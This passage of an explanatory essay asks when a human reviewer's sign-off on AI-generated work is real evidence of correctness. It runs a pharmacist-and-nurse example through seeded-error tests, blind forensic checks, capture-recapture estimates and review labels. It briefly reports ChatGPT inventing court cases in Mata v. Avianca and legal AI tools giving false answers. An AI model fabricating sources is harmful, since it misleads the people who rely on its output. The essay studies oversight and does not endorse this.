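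Some errors are much more likely to be discovered than others. A tenfold overdose may be obvious within hours, but if a dose is slightly too low, ward staff may conclude that the infection was stubborn. The penalty for a missed error could therefore make a reviewer's initials good evidence that the work has no obvious errors, but only weak evidence that it has no subtle ones.

Invented legal citations are a nearly ideal target for penalties because the other side's lawyers will look them up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over court papers that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the papers without reading the cases. Under American federal rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer who signed was therefore responsible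 for making that inquiry, but his signature was not evidence that he had done so.

Courts have since punished other lawyers for the same fault, so the threat of punishment doesn't make every signer check. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which specialised legal AI tools gave false information in 17 to 34 per cent of queries, though AI has improved since then. A lawyer who fears a fine will probably confirm that each case exists. It is harder to check whether the case supports the argument, and a mistake about that is less likely to lead to a fine.

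Loss of reputation can work like a fine. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that people who assert something should stake some of their reputation on it, so that others can keep track of how reliable they are. It also says that an author who turns out to be wrong shouldn't be able to dismiss the text as something an AI wrote. This can help the nurse only if she or someone she trusts hears about the pharmacist's mistakes. Liu, Li and colleagues propose recording who validated each piece of an AI's reasoning, which would make mistakes easier to trace.

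A penalty can also make a sign-off better evidence by making reviewers more selective about what they sign, even if they don't check any better. Suppose the pharmacist knows 80 per cent of the tables well and catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones among them, but catches none of the wrong ones in the other 20 per cent. Wrong tables are equally common in both groups, and he never rejects a correct table as wrong. If he reviews everything, he approves all the correct tables and 28 per cent of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. If fear of a penalty leads him to decline the unfamiliar tables, he approves 80 per cent of the correct tables and 8 per cent of the wrong ones, and the ratio rises to 10.

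The best case for treating a sign-off as evidence is that a reviewer who faces a penalty for errors will sign only work he can judge, so a nurse can infer something from his willingness to sign. But he has to be free to decline. If the hospital requires his initials on every table before the ward can use it, the penalty can't make him selective about what he signs.

### Blame without checking

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person nearest to a failure may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the people who chose it. A pharmacist with 200 tables to sign in an afternoon is in this position. He has no time to check them, so the threat of a penalty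 for errors gives the nurse no more reason to trust his initials.

Reviewers in other workplaces describe similar pressure. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report on an industry panel they held in 2026 at Victoria University of Wellington, New Zealand, and on organisations they spoke with. Staff with no expertise in a subject can now use AI to generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. An expert reviewer then spends hours correcting it and gives the final endorsement. Even at 30 minutes each, one person could produce 16 reports in an eight-hour day, far more than a reviewer could read properly.

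Tate and Yang estimate that writers used to do about 80 per cent of the work on an advanced draft and reviewers 20 per cent, and that the shares have now roughly reversed. When reviewers can't keep up, they sometimes "let it go". Some experts burn out and leave, and the junior colleagues who replace them may be more willing to trust the AI and sign quickly. These are impressions from conversations, not measurements, so we can't use them to estimate how many errors get through. But they illustrate how an organisation can keep a responsible person's name on every report while checking the reports less.

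Doctors have noticed the same mismatch. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, found 13 that leave responsibility with the clinician. Two others pointed out that vendors, developers and the people who design hospital workflows increasingly influence the decisions. A doctor who signs treatment orders, interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, wondered "how much of that blame falls on the developers" when the AI is wrong. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) reports that organisations in banking, recruitment and biotechnology expect employees to defend AI decisions they didn't make and often don't fully understand.

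Onlookers may hold people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's, though perhaps only slightly. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), 633 people judged decision-makers who had followed advice. When the advice was selfish, they gave human advisers an average responsibility score of 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7, leaving slightly more of the responsibility with the person who had followed the AI.

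A company can also shift blame from its staff to its AI. *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a company that blamed its AI in court for denials that its staff had approved in large numbers. The staff's approvals were poor evidence that the denials were right, regardless of who was held responsible.

### What the law requires

Some laws require a person to review an AI's decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Kupfer and colleagues argue that to comply, an employer who uses AI to screen applicants needs a reviewer who actively assesses the results rather than passively approving them.

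Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

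These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

When Article 14 applies, it could improve the evidence by giving reviewers the information and authority they need to reject an AI's output, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when corrections took extra effort. A recruiter could have a working override button, training on automation bias and full legal responsibility, and still rarely find the AI's mistakes. A student with no legal duty could recalculate every cell of the pharmacist's table, and the nurse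 would have excellent evidence if the student's figures matched.

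## How can an outsider tell whether a sign-off means anything?

The nurse can't watch the pharmacist review a table, and she couldn't judge his calculations if she did. She is in the position of the novice in Goldman's paper, which lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give
- how many other experts agree with them
- what third parties think of them, as shown by ratings, degrees and licences
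- their interests and biases
- their track records

The pharmacist initials the table without explaining why he thinks it is correct. If he did explain, the nurse could judge his argument only indirectly, for example by whether he had an answer to every objection, and Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than he is. Further signatures add little if the signers copied one another. The pharmacist's licence is more useful, because skilled reviewers find more errors. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites research on code inspection in which reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found. But the nurse can't tell from the licence whether he used his skill on this table.

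A reviewer's interests can give the nurse a reason to doubt his sign-off. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The nurse might discount a pharmacist's approval if he had persuaded the hospital to buy the software. But if he has no such interest, she still doesn't know whether he checked.

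### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's latest answer may still be able to check earlier ones, because a question that is too hard at one time can become easy later. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to tell. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose a fault can see that the car runs after the mechanic has repaired it. An expert who keeps being right about questions with many possible answers probably isn't just lucky.

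A reviewer chooses between two answers, and "approve" is usually the right one. If the software gets 99 tables in 100 right, a pharmacist who signs everything is right 99 per cent of the time. To find out what he contributes, someone has to compare the accuracy of the tables he approved with the accuracy of all the tables he received. Suppose later checks show that 90 per cent of all the drafts were correct, and 97 per cent of those he approved. The odds of being correct are then 9 to 1 for a draft and 97 to 3 for an approved table. Dividing the second odds by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6.

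Outsiders often can't get such records. Goldman points out that a juror can't find out how often an expert witness has been right. Undiscovered errors also make a record look better than it is.

### Testing a reviewer with seeded errors

A hospital can create a track record for its pharmacist by planting errors. Someone else alters a few tables, mixes them with the ordinary ones, and counts how many of the altered tables the pharmacist sends back. That person then removes any the pharmacist missed before they reach the ward.

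Suppose he catches 24 of 30 seeded errors. The best estimate of his detection rate is 80 per cent, but with so few errors the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 90.5 per cent. If he also rejects 5 per cent of correct tables, the best estimate of his sign-off's likelihood ratio is 4.75, but it could be as low as 2.5 or as high as 10. A nurse who was 90 per cent confident in a table before his sign-off should then be between 96 and 99 per cent confident.

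If he caught 240 of 300 seeded errors, the range for the ratio would narrow to about 3.8 to 6. But if he reviews 20 tables a day and one in 20 contains a seeded error, he gets only one a day, so 30 would take 30 working days and 300 would take more than a year.

Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) works out the statistics of a method, due to Mills, in which programmers insert known errors into a program and then test it. Suppose the pharmacist catches 24 of the 30 planted errors and also finds 8 real ones. If the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, he found about 80 per cent of those too, so there were about 10 and he missed about 2.

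### Planted weapons

All these calculations assume that planted errors are like real ones. Airports have tested this assumption more thoroughly than most workplaces. At many of them, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who presses a button to report a threat learns at once whether it was planted.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They needed about 100 images per officer to separate better officers from worse ones with a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for a rough first indication. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, call for a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images per officer, depending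 on the period. The test became less informative as the officers improved, because their scores moved closer together near the top.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers who did well on the planted images were more likely to find these items, so the images measure a relevant skill. But officers found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who detects 90 per cent of planted threats shouldn't be expected to detect 90 per cent of actual ones. A hospital could likewise use seeded errors to compare two pharmacists, yet still overestimate how many real errors either catches.

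Buser and colleagues also could not calculate a likelihood ratio, because they had no usable data on false alarms. An officer who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. A hospital that seeds errors therefore also has to count the correct tables that the pharmacist sends back.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) offer a likely reason why the planted threats were easier. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 images from an airport's records. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34 per cent looked wrong in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Officers could learn to look for these signs instead of weapons.

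The number of planted errors matters too, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer of the objects in each image when few images contained a target. If a hospital tests its pharmacist for one afternoon with errors in half the tables, it will probably overestimate his detection rate on an ordinary day. Planting a few errors every week would give a fairer result, and any extra vigilance this caused would last as long as the planting continued.

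### Disguising the test

People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that declared tests may overstate forensic examiners' accuracy, and a 1977 national study of American crime laboratories found more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones.

The crime laboratory in Houston tests its analysts with cases disguised as real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory's quality staff submitted 973 cases with known answers between 2015 and 2018, under invented names and in police packaging. Analysts had completed 901 of these and recognised 51 as tests. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer's, fingerprints that were too good, and a gun that "smelled familiar" to one examiner. The laboratory gives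 analysts a coffee-shop gift card for correctly identifying a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess, so that it can improve the disguise.

Even a few recognised tests can distort the results from a small sample. Suppose the pharmacist recognises 10 of the 30 altered tables by a change of font and sends those 10 back. He has caught only 14 of the other 20, or 70 per cent, and the likelihood ratio of his sign-off drops from 4.75 to about 3.2.

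Results also depend on what counts as a pass. Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. But in one of them, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, and the analyst ran the drug test, which made the fingerprint examination impossible. The laboratory responded by adding a third check of the box.

### Planted faults in code

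In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. These ranged from duplicated code to a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Developers working without AI found a median of 50 per cent of the faults.

To keep the faults realistic, Tufano and colleagues based them on a published classification of problems that reviewers had found in real code. This is sensible, but such a list leaves out whatever reviewers always miss. A hospital that seeds only the kinds of errors its pharmacists have caught before, which are mostly slips, won't learn how often they miss wrong assumptions.

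### Signs that a review took place

People who rely on a sign-off rarely have the results of a seeded test, but they may be able to find out how many tables the pharmacist rejects, how long he takes or what he writes.

A low rejection rate can mean that the work is good or that the reviewer isn't checking it. Suppose a reviewer rejects one table in 100. If the software gets 99 per cent of tables right, he may be catching nearly all of its errors. If it gets only 90 per cent right, he is catching at most a tenth of them, and his sign-off has a likelihood ratio of no more than about 1.1. So the rejection rate is useful mainly to someone who knows the software's error rate, and even then it only sets an upper limit on how many errors he catches. A high rate can also mislead, since he could be rejecting tables at random. It also matters whether a rejection stops the work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering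 Reliable Coding Agents*, describes "advisory" reviews, in which the system records a rejection but the work can still go ahead.

Review time is better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. Nobody can recalculate 60 doses in 20 seconds, but a pharmacist who takes 20 minutes may still miss an error. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a list that named every planted fault. Reviews that started from the list usually reported all the faults, while reviews without any AI help reported about half, yet the time spent did not differ significantly. Time was an equally poor guide to review quality in Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment.

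The total review time doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on each part. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment that recorded how long each file in a program change was visible on the reviewer's screen. A similar log for the dosing table could show whether the pharmacist opened every page, but not whether he read them.

Tufano and colleagues found that written comments can mislead badly, even though they look like stronger evidence. In their study, some developers started from a review that ChatGPT wrote using GPT-4, a model since surpassed.

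| Average per review | Without AI | Starting from ChatGPT's review |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 16.3 | 27.8 |
| Problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% |

About seven of the 11.8 problems came from ChatGPT's review. Two outside developers rated the additional problems ChatGPT raised as less serious, on average, than the planted faults. Anyone who judged these reviews by length would have preferred the AI-assisted ones, which caught no more of the planted faults.

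A comment is better evidence when it identifies a serious error that other people can confirm, such as the wrong base in the converter, because it proves that the reviewer, or an AI the reviewer used, caught at least one error. A lack of comments proves little, because a correct table may not need any.

Records of checks can show that a check took place. Jarmak recommends asking whether the check ran at all and whether it ran on this piece of work, and ties each result to a specific version of the work and of the checking tool. Such a record would keep a nurse from relying on initials from February for a table that someone regenerated in March. But it wouldn't show that the check could have found the error. The pharmacist might have compared all 60 doses with a guideline that doesn't cover dialysis.

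An outsider could also ask reviewers what share of the defects they think they caught. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) cites a study in which software inspectors made this estimate, with a median error of zero. The paper still recommends adding objective criteria, because decisions that rest only on such estimates are hard for others to follow. The inspectors also didn't have an AI's answer in front of them, and seeing one can raise people's confidence whether or not the AI is right.

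### Checking the reviewer's results

Audits of outcomes come closer to answering the nurse's question, because they concern whether approved work was correct. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 239 security defects in Chromium OS, an operating system, that had escaped code review. Such an audit proves that reviewers missed particular errors, and those errors would make realistic seeds for later tests. It gives no detection rate unless someone also counts the errors reviewers caught. It also includes only the defects people have discovered so far, so a short list may mean that the reviews were good or that nobody has looked. Instead of waiting for complaints, an auditor can check approved work against its source, as Bui and Mai did when they recalculated forecast errors from the original measurements.

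A hospital could also have a second pharmacist blindly recheck a random sample of approved tables. The Houston laboratory does something similar with bullets and cartridge cases. In 8 of 40 blind second examinations, the two examiners reached different conclusions but agreed after discussion. A difference shows that at least one examiner was mistaken or more cautious than the other, but not which one. Examiners who agree may also have made the same mistake.

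An outsider can use the overlap between two reviews to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose two pharmacists separately check the same 200 drafts. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 8 that the first also found. The first pharmacist therefore caught 80 per cent of the errors the second found. If the first pharmacist caught 80 per cent of all the errors, there were 15 in total. Together they found 14, so about one remains.

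According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied capture-recapture to software inspections in 1992. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam warn that the method's assumptions don't fully hold for inspections, so it underestimates how many faults remain. If two reviewers tend to find the same easy errors, their findings will overlap more than the method assumes, and both will look more thorough than they are.

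### Labels

Readers often see a label on AI-generated work instead of a reviewer's name or initials. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a first-year economics course at a British university. For half of the course, students received podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides generated by Google's NotebookLM. These carried both the label "AI-generated and academically verified" and the name of the teaching assistant who had checked them.

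She compared definitions with the lecture slides, made sure diagrams used the course's terms, and confirmed that the course documents supported the quiz answers. The first drafts weren't good enough to release, so she revised the prompts or had the software regenerate sections. The work took about half an hour a week, most of it spent checking. Students couldn't have learned any of this from the label, which would have been the same if she had only skimmed the files.

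Interviews and feedback from 36 students suggest that they relied on what they knew of the reviewer, their graduate teaching assistant (GTA). One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." Another had been listening for mistakes and relaxed after noticing the label, while a third became more critical and asked deeper questions. Nobody measured how many errors the GTA caught, so it's unclear whether relaxing was wise.

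The share of exam marks below an important grade boundary was 24.7 percentage points lower than the other half of the course would have predicted. But no students received the same materials unchecked, so the improvement may have come from the extra materials rather than the checking. Dang and Nguyen also warn that a label can keep its effect after the checking behind it has become cursory, for instance because the amount of AI material grows faster than the time for checking it. They recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when.

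Some reviewers may see little need to check. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly students and researchers, try an AI system that drafts literature reviews and requires the user's approval at several points. After about 15 minutes, 22 of them rated their trust in its summaries and reports, without additional human checking, at 4 or 5 out of 5, while 19 rated it at 1 or 2.

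These ratings measure attitudes after a short trial. Nobody completed a full literature review, and Islam and colleagues didn't measure how carefully anyone checked. But a reviewer who trusts the summaries can approve every step and leave the same record as one who reads the sources, so someone who sees "human-reviewed" on the finished report can't tell which kind of reviewer approved it.

### What an informative sign-off would state

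A sign-off would be more useful to an outsider if it stated:

- what the reviewer checked, including the version and the parts covered
- what he checked it against, such as a named guideline or the original data
- how he checked it, including any tools he used and whether he had already seen the AI's answer
- what he did not check

On the dosing table, the pharmacist might write: "Version 3, 4 March. I recalculated the 20 doses for adults under 70 kg from the hospital's formula before opening the draft. I compared the other 40 with last year's approved table. I did not check whether the formula is suitable for patients on dialysis."

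He could copy the same note onto every table without doing the work, but a specific claim is easier to test than initials. A colleague could ask to see the 20 calculations, or the hospital could plant an error among those doses and see whether he finds it.

The nurse can also use the note to see whether the pharmacist's check covers a particular patient. He recalculated 20 doses, including the one for her 62-kilogram patient. If her next patient is on dialysis, she knows the pharmacist hasn't checked whether the formula applies, and she can call him before giving the drug.
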